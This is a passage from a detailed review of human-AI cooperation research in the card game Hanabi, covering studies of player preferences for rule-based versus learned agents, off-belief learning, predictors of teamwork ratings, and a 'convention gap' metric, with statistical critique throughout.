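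Each participant played only three games with each agent, using whatever decks came up, which added to the noise in the scores. This doesn't favour either agent, but it makes a real difference between them harder to detect. One participant's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points out of a possible 75. Having two people play each deck, as Hu's team did, would have removed some of this variation.

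Siu's team deliberately did not control the decks. They thought Hu's team had tested a narrow part of the game by using only two decks, although Hu and colleagues report separate comparisons for 20. Siu's team could probably have had both variety and a fair comparison by drawing many decks and using each one with both agents.

The individual scores show no sign that random variation hid a real advantage for SmartBot. Of the ten participants whose total scores with the two agents differed most, six scored higher with the Other-Play agent, including four of the five with the largest differences.

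### Which partner people preferred

In the final questionnaire, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, better at Hanabi and better at understanding the game. All seven results remained significant after correction for the number of questions tested.

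The exception was mental workload, on which participants were split. Some found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had stopped trying to cooperate with it, so their low workload wasn't the good sign it normally is. After the agent didn't act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and later said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

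Siu's team single out three participants who scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent, the highest score anyone reached with it. One of them did so twice. All three gave the strongest possible rating in favour of SmartBot. The table shows their total scores over three games with each agent, along with those of Participant 2, who had the highest combined total in the study.

| Participant | Self-rated experience | Played first with | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
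| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 7 | Other-Play | 57 | 28 | Strongest rating |
| 19 | 7 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | Strongest rating |
| 20 | 6 | Other-Play | 70 | 35 | Strongest rating |
| 2 | 7 | Other-Play | 68 | 54 | One step below |

Participant 20 scored twice as many points with the Other-Play agent and still strongly preferred SmartBot. I think these four cases are better evidence than the comparison of averages that players' preferences can differ from their scores, because the cases don't depend on the two agents being equally good. However, they involve only four people, all experts.

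Participants tended to say that the team was playing well and that the game had gone well when the score was higher, although both correlations were weak (about 0.28). Their ratings of how well the agent had played did not correlate significantly with the score, so participants could apparently see that the team had done well without giving the agent credit.

Co-author Ross Allen described participants' reaction to the Other-Play agent in TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning frustrates humans in teamplay, MIT study finds* (2021): "In short, they hated it." An article on the study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports that the agent's play stressed one participant enough to cause a headache. Another thought SmartBot was dumb but workable, whereas the Other-Play agent understood the rules but didn't play like a member of a team.

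The laboratory's article also states that all 29 participants reported a clear preference for SmartBot. The statistical tests in the paper show only that the average answer was significantly on SmartBot's side of neutral, which could be true even if several participants preferred the other agent. All 29 may well have preferred SmartBot, but the paper's text gives individual preferences only for the four participants in the table above.

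### Experts and novices

In the ratings after each game, experts scored the Other-Play agent far lower than novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Novices rated the two agents about the same. The gap between experts and novices appeared on five statements, which covered how well the team was playing, how good the teamwork was, whether the participant understood the agent's intentions, whether the agent understood theirs, and how comfortable they felt playing with it.

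The gap between experts and novices was more than one standard deviation on four of these statements, which is large for a study of this kind. It was about three quarters of a standard deviation on "the team is playing well".

The follow-up tests behind these figures treated the 87 ratings of each agent as independent, although 29 people had given three each. This makes the results look more certain than they are. In the worst case, where each person gave the same rating three times, the test statistics would shrink by about 40%. The four larger gaps would still be significant, but the gap in team play would be borderline.

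Distrust showed up less clearly in these ratings than in the final questionnaire. Siu's team did not report a significant effect of agent or experience on the statement "I do not trust the agent." People may have judged trust differently once they had two agents to compare.

Siu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of recognition-primed decisions. According to Klein, experts under uncertainty usually recognise the situation as a familiar type and know from experience what to do, which takes much less mental effort than weighing up all their options. If a partner's moves don't fit any familiar type, experts lose this advantage and have to work everything out from scratch. Novices lose less because they have fewer patterns to rely on in the first place.

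This explanation fits the ratings well, and better than the idea that experts are harsher judges, since harsher judges should have rated SmartBot lower too. But the experiment didn't measure how people made their decisions, and the one other piece of evidence that Siu's team offer is weak. More experienced players scored significantly higher than less experienced ones with SmartBot but not with the Other-Play agent, as one would expect if only SmartBot let them use their knowledge. However, the correlations between experience and score were 0.25 and 0.19, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

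More specifically, experts may have misread the agent's hints. Hu's team noticed that a SAD + Other-Play agent tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or as the first half of a message that a rank hint would complete. They found this easy to understand but not typical of seasoned players. H-Group players would normally take such a hint as a signal to play the card, so an expert who did the same might lose a life on a card it was meant to save. A novice who took the hint literally would keep the card. This is a guess, because Siu's participants played with a slightly different type of agent and the paper doesn't report which hints went wrong.

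Because a large share of the participants were experts, the overall preference for SmartBot mostly reflects the views of people who already had firm expectations about how a partner should play. The preference might be much weaker among beginners. The similar ratings from novices don't settle this, because ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Experts are the right people to ask for some purposes, because Siu's team argue that the first users of AI at work will often be specialists. Co-author Hosea Siu gives the example of an assistant for missile defence, whose users might have done the job for 25 years. The team also mention that some players of the video game Dota 2 had a similar reaction to OpenAI Five, a team of learned agents. But Allen warned against extrapolating from Hanabi to games and settings his team hadn't tested.

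### Learning, or unfamiliar conventions?

The experiment compared only one learned agent with one rule-based agent, so it doesn't establish that people generally prefer rule-based partners to learned ones, although the paper's discussion partly suggests this. Unlike the Other-Play agent, SmartBot also used conventions that people know. Either that or its rule-based design could explain why people preferred it.

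Rules written by a programmer can be hard for people to follow. HatBot, another of the rule-based agents that Bard's team tested, treats each hint as a number. It works out a recommended move for every other player, using a procedure they all know. It then adds up the numbers of these moves, takes the remainder after a division, and gives the hint that stands for that remainder. Each partner can see every hand except their own, so they can work out what HatBot recommended to the others and subtract it to find their own move. Bard's team say that people could learn this system but wouldn't find it intuitive. O'Dwyer, in *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), calls a strategy of this kind "very bot-friendly". HatBot was designed for five players, but a related agent also plays with two.

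A learned agent can also pick up familiar conventions if it trains with a partner that uses them, or with models of human decisions. To separate the two explanations, a study would need agents of all four kinds:

| | Conventions people know | Conventions people don't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rule-based** | SmartBot | An agent like HatBot |
| **Learned** | An agent trained with human-like partners | The Other-Play agent |

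Siu's team tested only SmartBot and the Other-Play agent, so their results can't show whether people disliked the learned agent because of its conventions. The conventions would explain the dislike if people disliked a HatBot-style agent as much as the Other-Play agent and liked a learned agent with familiar conventions as much as SmartBot. If they disliked both learned agents, the cause would be something else that training produces, such as occasional moves that make no sense under any convention.

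I suspect conventions account for most of the preference. The strongest hint is that experts, who know the most conventions, disliked the Other-Play agent far more than novices did. A general dislike of learned agents would not easily explain why novices rated the two partners alike.

The format of the experiment also made unfamiliar conventions harder to cope with. As Siu and colleagues point out, people who play Hanabi together often agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong. Their participants could do neither with the agents, and had only three games to get used to each one. The study didn't test whether explanations would help, but Allen expects that people would trust the Other-Play agent more if it could explain its moves after a game, even if it played the same way.

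A later experiment came closer to a fair comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with an RL agent called Rainbow. The designers of Piers derived its rules from human play, and Rainbow learned the game by playing with Piers. Rainbow therefore had to learn to act on Piers's hints and give hints Piers could use, which should make their conventions much more alike than those of SmartBot and the Other-Play agent. The researchers ran the experiment to validate questionnaires about cooperation, but the same design could help show whether people object to learned partners even when the conventions are familiar.

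## Hanabi in 2025: which traits of an agent predict how people rate it

The 2021 experiment tested only one agent of each kind. Four of its eight researchers later ran a larger experiment with 241 participants and eight agents, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They first measured traits of each agent without human players, such as how varied its actions are and how well it plays with other agents. Then they had people play with the agents and rate them, and checked which traits correlated with high ratings. Developers could use a trait that predicts ratings to screen new agents, or reward agents for it in training, without recruiting people each time.

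### The experiment

The eight agents included SmartBot, the Other-Play agent, agents trained by a newer method called off-belief learning (OBL), and an agent that chose its moves at random. Each participant played with two of the eight, which makes 482 pairings of a person with an agent, or about 60 per agent if the researchers spread them evenly. Participants rated several statements about each partner, and Siu's team added the answers into one teamwork rating.

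Participants could also press a button when they found one of the agent's moves questionable. This linked their complaints to particular moves, whereas a questionnaire records an overall impression. People can see the agent's cards and the agent can't, so they easily notice its mistakes. But they may also blame it for bad luck, such as when it discards the last red 4 with no way to know what the card was.

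A single rating simplifies statistical analysis, but two agents can get the same total for different reasons, for instance because people trust one and understand the other. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* instead developed separate scales for perceived cooperativity and the perception of being a team. It drew on 409 people in three studies, including the Hanabi games with Piers and Rainbow.

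### Off-belief learning, step by step

Other-Play stops agents from using codes that depend on the names of the colours, but it allows others, such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card". All these codes work because the player who receives a hint draws conclusions from the partner's decision to give it. In self-play, those conclusions can be anything the two copies of the agent happen to settle on. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) targets these inferences.

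When Alice hints "green", Bob knows for certain only that the card is green. Whether he can infer more depends on Alice's policy, which a stranger doesn't know. OBL fixes the policy that Bob assumes. It trains a new policy, $\pi_1$, as if both players had chosen all their past actions by an older policy, $\pi_0$, and will choose all their future actions by $\pi_1$. The value of a position is then

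$$V(x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x, \pi_0)\, V_{\pi_1}(h)$$

Here $x$ is everything a player has seen so far, and $h$ is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. $P(h \mid x, \pi_0)$ is the probability of $h$ given $x$, if everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. $V_{\pi_1}(h)$ is the average reward from then on if everyone follows $\pi_1$.

For level 1, $\pi_0$ is a player that acts at random. A random player's hint of "red" has nothing to do with whether the red card is playable, so Bob learns only that the card is red. At the start of a game, he still gives it a 30% chance of being a 1, so he keeps the card. But a level 1 player learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of literal information. A level 1 Alice would do better to hint "1", since every 1 is playable while the stacks are empty.

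Level 2 takes level 1 as its $\pi_0$. Level 1 players give hints that help, so Bob can now infer that a hinted card is more likely to be useful. How much more likely depends on level 1's habits. Suppose a level 1 Alice hinted "red" three times as often when the card was playable as when it wasn't. Bob's 30% would then rise to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 3}{0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 56\%$$

Level 3 uses level 2 as its $\pi_0$, and so on. At every level, the agent interprets its partner's past actions as those of a player one level down, but expects the partner to play at the agent's own level from now on.

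These two assumptions contradict each other in any real game. Hu's team use a small game to show why OBL needs both. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch on a light with no penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can end the game for a reward of 0.5 or guess, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

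Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 points with their own copies, but agents from separate runs disagree about the code half the time and then lose 10. An agent that prepares for a partner who will keep acting at random ends the game at once, because it would gain nothing by giving up points to inform someone who ignores what he sees. Level 1 OBL agents attach no meaning to the light but expect Bob to use what he can see, so they remove the barrier and earn 5 points, including with partners from separate runs.

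Hanabi has far too many possible histories to list, so Hu's team trained a neural network on games played by $\pi_0$ to guess a player's own hand, one card at a time. At each step of OBL training, the algorithm replaces the agent's real hand with one drawn from this network, simulates the agent's move and its partner's reply, and trains the agent on the rewards from that imaginary game. Suppose Alice starts hinting "red" only when Bob's newest card is playable. The imaginary hands don't preserve that link, so Bob gets no extra reward for acting on it, and the convention never forms.

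Hu and colleagues prove that each $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one OBL policy if the players take turns and the designers fix how much randomness the policy keeps. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same conventions, and in Hanabi they very nearly did. The table gives average scores, counting a game as 0 if the team loses its third life. The last column shows each agent's score when paired with a human proxy trained on games from an online platform.

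| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, separate runs | With the human proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 without conventions. It already knows the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. Higher levels rely more on inference. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that plays succeed more often than the literal odds predict, by a margin that grows with each level. Most of the improvement with the human proxy comes from the first step of inference, between levels 1 and 2.

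Hu's team thought OBL agents would probably also do much better than Other-Play agents with real people, but they tested the agents only with a proxy for human players.

### Learned partners that people liked

In the 2025 experiment, OBL agents earned some of the highest teamwork ratings. People can therefore prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one.

The result also fits the idea that unfamiliar conventions caused much of the dislike in 2021. Like the Other-Play agent, OBL agents learn without human games, but their hints start from the literal meaning, which every player knows from the rules. Level 2 adds the inference, which beginners also make, that a partner probably had a good reason to point at a card. However, OBL and Other-Play agents differ in more than their conventions, so the ratings alone don't establish the cause.

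The participants' inexperience may have helped. Only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher. A beginner knows few conventions to misapply and works well with a partner who takes hints almost literally, though someone who has played the H-Group's system for years might find the same partner slow.

### Measuring an agent without people

An agent's self-play score is the easiest trait to measure, since it takes only two copies of the agent. But the score doesn't drop when the copies use a private code, such as "red" to mean "play your newest card".

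Cross-play with agents built by other methods would quickly expose such a code, because the partner would play the wrong cards. But the result depends on which partners the researchers choose. Hu's level 4 agents averaged 21.78 points with a partner trained to prefer colour hints but only 14.46 with one that preferred rank hints. A pool with more partners of the first kind would make the same agents look like better teammates.

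Action entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. If it takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

A player in two-player Hanabi has up to 20 moves: play or discard any of five cards, or name any of five colours or five ranks. An agent that chose among them with equal probability would have an entropy of $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, and one that always made the same move would have an entropy of 0. An agent whose hints only name ranks would usually have a lower entropy than one that also hints colours.

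Neither high nor low entropy is good in itself. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that an agent has low entropy if it sends the same message whatever it sees, which tells its partner nothing. An agent that reliably uses one message for each situation also has low entropy if researchers measure it within each situation, but this agent may be easy to understand. Lowe's team therefore considers the measure's usefulness questionable.

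Instantaneous coordination measures how closely one player's action follows from what the other has just done. Lowe and colleagues define it as the mutual information between one agent's message $m$ and the other agent's next action $a$:

$$IC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m) \log_2 \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Suppose Alice gives a hint on half her turns, and Bob plays a card on half of his. If he plays after every hint and never otherwise, $IC$ is 1 bit. If he plays after three quarters of her hints and a quarter of her other turns, $IC$ falls to about 0.19 bits. If he ignores her hints and plays equally often whatever she does, $IC$ is 0.

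An agent that listens well can also score 0. Suppose Bob plays a hinted red card when the red stack needs it and keeps it when the stack doesn't, and treats blue cards the same way. He uses every hint. But if he plays after half of the "red" hints and half of the "blue" hints, the colour Alice names does not predict whether he plays. This happens because the formula averages over situations. Lowe's team give a more abstract example of the same problem. In contrast, an agent that plays its fifth card after every colour hint could score highly, though a person would find it baffling.

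The remaining measures count moves that are bad given the information the agent has. In game theory, one action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Suppose Bob knows that a card is a red 1 and that a red 1 is already on the red stack. Playing the card costs a life, while discarding it recovers an information token, so he has no reason to play it unless the team already has all its tokens.

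Discarding a card known to be playable is nearly as hard to defend, because it gives up a guaranteed point. An expert might do it if their partner held another copy and the team badly needed a hint token. But most people who see an agent do it will conclude that it doesn't understand the game or has ignored their hints about that card.

### How closely the traits track the ratings

Siu's team conclude that an agent's action diversity, its dominated moves and its ability to play with other agents predict a person's rating of it better than the score the two achieve together. The correlation with rating was 0.203 for team score and 0.332 for instantaneous coordination. Squaring these figures shows that team score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings and instantaneous coordination for about 11%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

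The gap between the two figures is less informative than it looks, partly because Siu's team fitted instantaneous coordination with a parabola, which can never fit the same data worse than a straight line. Team score also varies among people who played with the same agent, because it includes the luck of the deck and each person's own skill. Instantaneous coordination is a fixed property of the agent, so it has the same value for all of them.

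A fixed trait of an agent can't explain why two people rate that agent differently. If differences between agents accounted for a fifth of all the variation in ratings, even a trait that correlated perfectly with the agents' average ratings would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ with individual ratings. A correlation of 0.332 could then reflect quite a strong relationship across agents. This limit doesn't apply to team score, which can differ between people who play with the same agent.

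The random agent complicates the comparison further, and the analysis gives correlations both with and without it. People dislike a partner that moves at random, and such an agent also has extreme values on many of the traits. If a trait had no relation to the ratings of the seven other agents, adding one agent five standard deviations above their average on the trait and five below it on the rating would produce a correlation of about −0.76. That correlation would show that people dislike random play, but it wouldn't help a developer choose between two competent agents, so the results without the random agent are more useful.

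Errors in the paper also make small differences between traits hard to rely on. Some figures in its appendix differ from those in the main results table. The text gives a rate below 0.5% for non-random agents playing cards known to be unplayable, but the paper's table of agent traits contradicts this.

### Many people, few agents

Ratings from 241 people give a good estimate of how much people like each of these eight agents. They are much weaker evidence of which traits make an agent likeable, because there are only eight agents to compare, or seven without the random agent, however many people take part.

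Economists know the problem from studies that attach a regional figure, such as a state's unemployment rate, to individual people's records. Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, warned that the usual methods treat such records as independent when they typically aren't. Cameron and Miller, in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, add that the standard errors can be far too small, and that the standard correction needs many groups.

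The usual standard error can be much too small even when ratings of the same agent are only slightly correlated. If each agent has $m$ ratings, and the unexplained parts of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the usual method underestimates the variance of a trait's estimated effect by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 60 ratings per agent and $\rho = 0.05$, the factor is 3.95, so the true standard error is about twice the usual one.

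One can also average each agent's ratings and analyze the averages. With seven agents, a straight-line correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and a parabola must fit even more closely. Siu's team also tested several traits, which raises the odds that one will appear to predict ratings by chance.

Brain-imaging research suggests how much such results can shrink. Studies in that field often show many people the same few pictures and then draw conclusions about pictures in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found that standardised effects frequently fell by half or more once the analysis treated the pictures as a sample. The Hanabi agents are also a small sample, so researchers would need many more of them, ideally including versions of one agent that differ in a single trait.

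### Bad discards and lost trust

According to the 2025 analysis, each one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards playable cards is associated with a teamwork rating nine points lower. The non-random agents' rates ranged only from 0 to 0.5%, so the estimate accounts for a difference of at most about 4.5 points among them.

These discards were also so rare that most people can't have seen many. An agent takes roughly 30 turns in a two-player game, so even if it had a 0.5% chance of a bad discard on every turn, it would make one every six or seven games. A few shocking moves could still have a lasting effect on how the people who saw them rated the agent. But if people who didn't see any also gave it lower ratings, something else must have bothered them, perhaps other weaknesses common in agents that sometimes throw away playable cards.

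It is still plausible that such moves destroy trust. They are among the few mistakes that a beginner can recognise with confidence, and they waste the person's limited hints. To test this, researchers could give half the participants a version of the same agent that can't make these moves. In 2021, Siu and colleagues proposed a filter that blocks a learned agent's "obvious" mistakes, along with a training penalty for moves that break trust. If the filtered version got much better ratings at a similar score, the moves themselves would explain the unfiltered version's lower ratings. Participants' use of the button would help show whether they had noticed the difference.

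### SmartBot and Other-Play again

People in the 2025 experiment rated SmartBot and the Other-Play agent about equally. Siu's team call this consistent with their earlier work, but participants in 2021 clearly favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions.

The 2021 and 2025 results are easier to reconcile if mainly experienced players have the preference. Most participants in 2021 were experts, and the novices among them rated the two agents about the same, as did the much less experienced participants of 2025. If experience explains the difference, the 2025 results give little reason to doubt the experts' ratings. Comparing the two agents among only the most experienced 2025 participants would test this directly, although few of them would have played with both.

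The format may also have mattered. In 2021, everyone played with both agents and then had to choose between them. In 2025, there were 28 possible pairs of agents, so if the pairs were equally common, only about nine people would have played with both SmartBot and the Other-Play agent. People may give two agents similar ratings when they rate them one at a time, yet strongly prefer one when asked to compare them.

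### Scores and preferences outside Hanabi

The weak link between score and preference also appears in a game without hints. In *Human-AI Collaboration: Trade-offs Between Performance and Preferences* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which a person and an agent chase moving targets worth different numbers of points. The five agents used the same planning program but differed in how much they took the person's intentions into account. After playing a round with each of two agents, participants chose the one they preferred.

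The "Ignorant" agent ignored which target the person was chasing. When targets were scarce, its teams scored highest, but people chose it only 20% of the time. The "Omit" agent avoided any target the person was heading for. Its teams scored almost as well, and people chose it 65% of the time. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams scored at least as well as Ignorant's, and Omit was still far more popular.

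Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect on which agent people chose. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and disliked being outscored more than outscoring the agent. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets the person was already chasing. A model based on scores and other objective measures predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A model based on people's ratings of the agents predicted 81% to 84%, but each person gave the ratings and made the choice within minutes of each other, so the two partly measure the same opinion.

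People sometimes prefer the agent that scores higher. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) collected data from 119 people. Its agent, which adapts to its partner, scored higher than two alternatives, and people rated it significantly better than one of them on fluency and trust.

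## How much people say beyond the literal hint, and how much agents miss

The participant who complained in 2021 that the Other-Play agent "just throws away" information had probably meant those hints to convey more than their literal content. Scores and ratings can't show how often agents miss this extra meaning. Researchers can measure it in Hanabi because every hint has an exact literal meaning and every play either succeeds or fails.

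### Hints as conversation

The philosopher H. P. Grice explained in 1975 how people convey more than their words state. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver assumes the garage is open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. Grice described four maxims that people follow in conversation and expect others to follow too. Two apply directly to Hanabi: a remark should be relevant, and it should not be ambiguous or obscure.

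Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, built two agents on these maxims. They started from an older rule-based agent, Outer, which gives hints mainly to add to its partner's knowledge. Suppose a person holds four red cards, none of them playable. The hint "red" conveys a lot of information, and an agent that plays only when it is certain can save that information for later. But a person will probably conclude that one of the red cards is playable, and may lose a life by playing it.

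The first new agent, Intentional, chooses its hints in three steps:

1. It decides what it wants the person to do with each card: play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it if necessary.
2. For each possible hint, it predicts what the person will do. It assumes that people act only on the cards a hint points to. They will play such a card if, as far as they know, it could be playable. If it can't be, they will discard it if it might be safe to lose.
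3. It rejects any hint that would lead to a wrong play or discard. Among the rest, it prefers hints that lead to plays over hints that lead to discards.

Suppose the stacks are empty and the person holds a red 1, a red 4 and a green 1. The agent hints "1", which should get two cards played. It rejects "red" because the person might play the 4, and "green" because that would get only one card played.

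The second agent, Full, also applies this reasoning to the hints it receives. If a person points to one of its cards and the card could be playable, Full plays it, whereas Intentional waits until it is certain.

Eger's team ran 10,000 simulated games for each pairing. The table gives the average scores, counting the cards played before a loss.

| | With Outer | With Intentional | With Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
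| **Outer** | 12.8 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| **Intentional** | 13.0 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| **Full** | 6.9 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Two Intentional agents score slightly less than two Outer agents. Each gives hints that a person would act on, but its partner waits until it is certain, and the game stalls. Full does badly when paired with Outer because Outer sometimes gives random hints, which Full treats as instructions.

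With human partners, the order of Outer and Intentional reversed. The team recruited 224 people, many of them through board game forums, and randomly assigned each an agent for the first game. People scored significantly higher with Intentional than with Outer (p < 0.0001) or Full (p = 0.03). Full's advantage over Outer was not quite significant (p = 0.07), because some people did very well with Full and many others did poorly. People could then play more games, each with a randomly chosen agent. Over all 1,211 games, Full was clearly better than Outer and no longer differed significantly from Intentional. Players may have learned how Full plays, but those who did poorly with the agents may also have stopped playing.

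Participants who rated an agent's play as more intentional also enjoyed it more (a rank correlation of 0.45) and thought it more skilful (0.52). The same people gave all these ratings after the same game, so a good result could have raised all of them.

In 2019, Liang, Proft and colleagues tested a related agent that reasoned about implied meaning, in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reports that 41% of the people who played with this agent thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% of those who played with an agent that chose its hints by a measure of information. The 2019 study had 246 completed surveys.

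Outer, Intentional and Full all follow rules that a programmer wrote, so learning doesn't explain the large differences between them. This supports the suspicion that the Other-Play agent's unfamiliar use of hints put people off in 2021 more than the training itself did.

### The odds of a literal play

Other studies describe what people add to the literal hint or ask players about their partners. *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2023) catalogues players' conventions, and *More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2024) compares how cooperative people found a rule-based agent and an RL agent. Such studies can identify a convention or a disappointing partner, but they don't measure how much of a hint's meaning the partner understands.

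Fukushima and colleagues propose such a number, the convention gap. For every card that someone plays, they calculate the probability that the play would fail if hints meant only what they literally say. They then compare the average of these probabilities with the share of plays that actually failed:

$$\text{Convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

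$N$ is the number of plays, $\hat{p}_i$ is the literal failure probability of play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means plays failed less often than expected from the literal information.

In the paper's worked example, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The remaining copies are:

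| Possible card | Copies the player can't see | Playable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight remaining copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a player makes many plays like this one and only 10% fail, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

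The example assumes that the player knows nothing about the other cards in the hand. In a real game, a hint about one card can change the odds for another. For instance, if hints show that a neighbouring card is the last unseen red 1, this card can't be a red 1. Fukushima's team therefore calculated each probability over all the hands that fit the hints.

### When the gap is zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games under three conditions:

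- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint points to.
- The player decides using only what has happened and been visible in the game.

Under these conditions, every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the record of the game is equally likely, so the literal probability is the true one, and no strategy for choosing cards can beat it in the long run. A partner who picks one of your cards at random and names its colour or rank would meet the second condition. When the team simulated partners that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

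If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. This does not require an elaborate convention. In one simulation, a partner that hinted playable cards and a player that played the hinted card produced a gap of 15.5 points. This could still be called a very simple convention, since the pair could have used hints as warnings instead. In recorded human games, outside information can also produce a gap, for example if the players chat or have seen the deck before.

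A gap of zero is also easy to misread, because an agent that plays only when it is certain will have one however informative its partner is. Its literal failure probability and its actual failure rate are both zero. The gap doesn't measure skill either. In games with people, Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 points but failed 15.4% of the time, while Intentional's and Outer's had gaps of zero and almost never failed.

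### People with people, and people with agents

The human pairs in the study come from the website Hanab.live. Fukushima's team removed unfinished games and bots, which left 425 games by 155 players. For games between people and AI partners, they used Eger and colleagues' public game logs, which include games recorded after the 2017 paper. They also simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based agents.

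| Who made the plays | Number of plays | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The people in human pairs took risks that would have been reckless if hints had only their literal meaning, yet they failed just 5.3% of the time. If they had always played the card with the best literal odds on those turns, they would have failed 15.6% of the time.

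The figure for the rule-based agents mostly reflects their caution. On 82% of their plays, the card was certain to succeed, so the gap was zero. Four of the seven agents play only cards that are certain to succeed. Another, called Flawed, will play a card with only a 25% chance of success, and it makes the overall figure negative. Several of the agents choose hints that point to playable cards, so their hints carry extra meaning, but their partners rarely act on it.

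The drop from 26.2 to 16.4 points between the two groups of people may not be due to the AI partners, because the groups also played on different websites, at different times and probably with different levels of experience.

Human pairs and people with AI partners differed most when they played cards that no hint had pointed to. Human pairs failed on 22% of these plays, compared with a 69% chance of failure based on the hints' literal content alone. People with AI partners failed on 84%, compared with a 72% chance on the same basis, so they did worse than chance. They may have seen a message in the agent's behaviour when there wasn't one, though such plays were only 5% of their total.

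### The same person with a different agent

Comparing people's results across the three agents avoids most of these problems, because everyone used the same website and played each game with a randomly chosen agent.

| Human plays with | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
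| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took about the same literal risks with all three agents, but about a third of their plays failed with Outer, roughly twice the rate with Intentional. They apparently kept treating Outer's hints as meaningful. When people played a card on their next move after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time if the hint came from Outer and about 8% of the time if it came from either of the other agents. If losing the third life counts as a score of zero, teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional.

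An agent can give its partner more literal information and still communicate worse. Outer ruled out 39% of the possibilities across the whole hand per hint, compared with about 36% for Full and Intentional. But only 44% of the cards its hints pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional.

Two of the 228 participants supplied 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. Leaving out those two participants changes the results only slightly: the overall gap goes from 16.4 to 16.8 points, and the difference between Full and Outer from 17.9 to 17.6. Giving every participant equal weight lowers the overall gap to 14.6. The pattern also holds within individuals. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, and 20 of 21 had a larger gap with Intentional than with Outer.

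The order of Full and Intentional is less certain because it depends on how one weights the participants. All three agents come from a single study, and the results don't show exactly what the players were thinking. Someone who worked out what Full intended could have had a similar gap to someone who habitually played the last card it pointed to.

### Hints that point to another card

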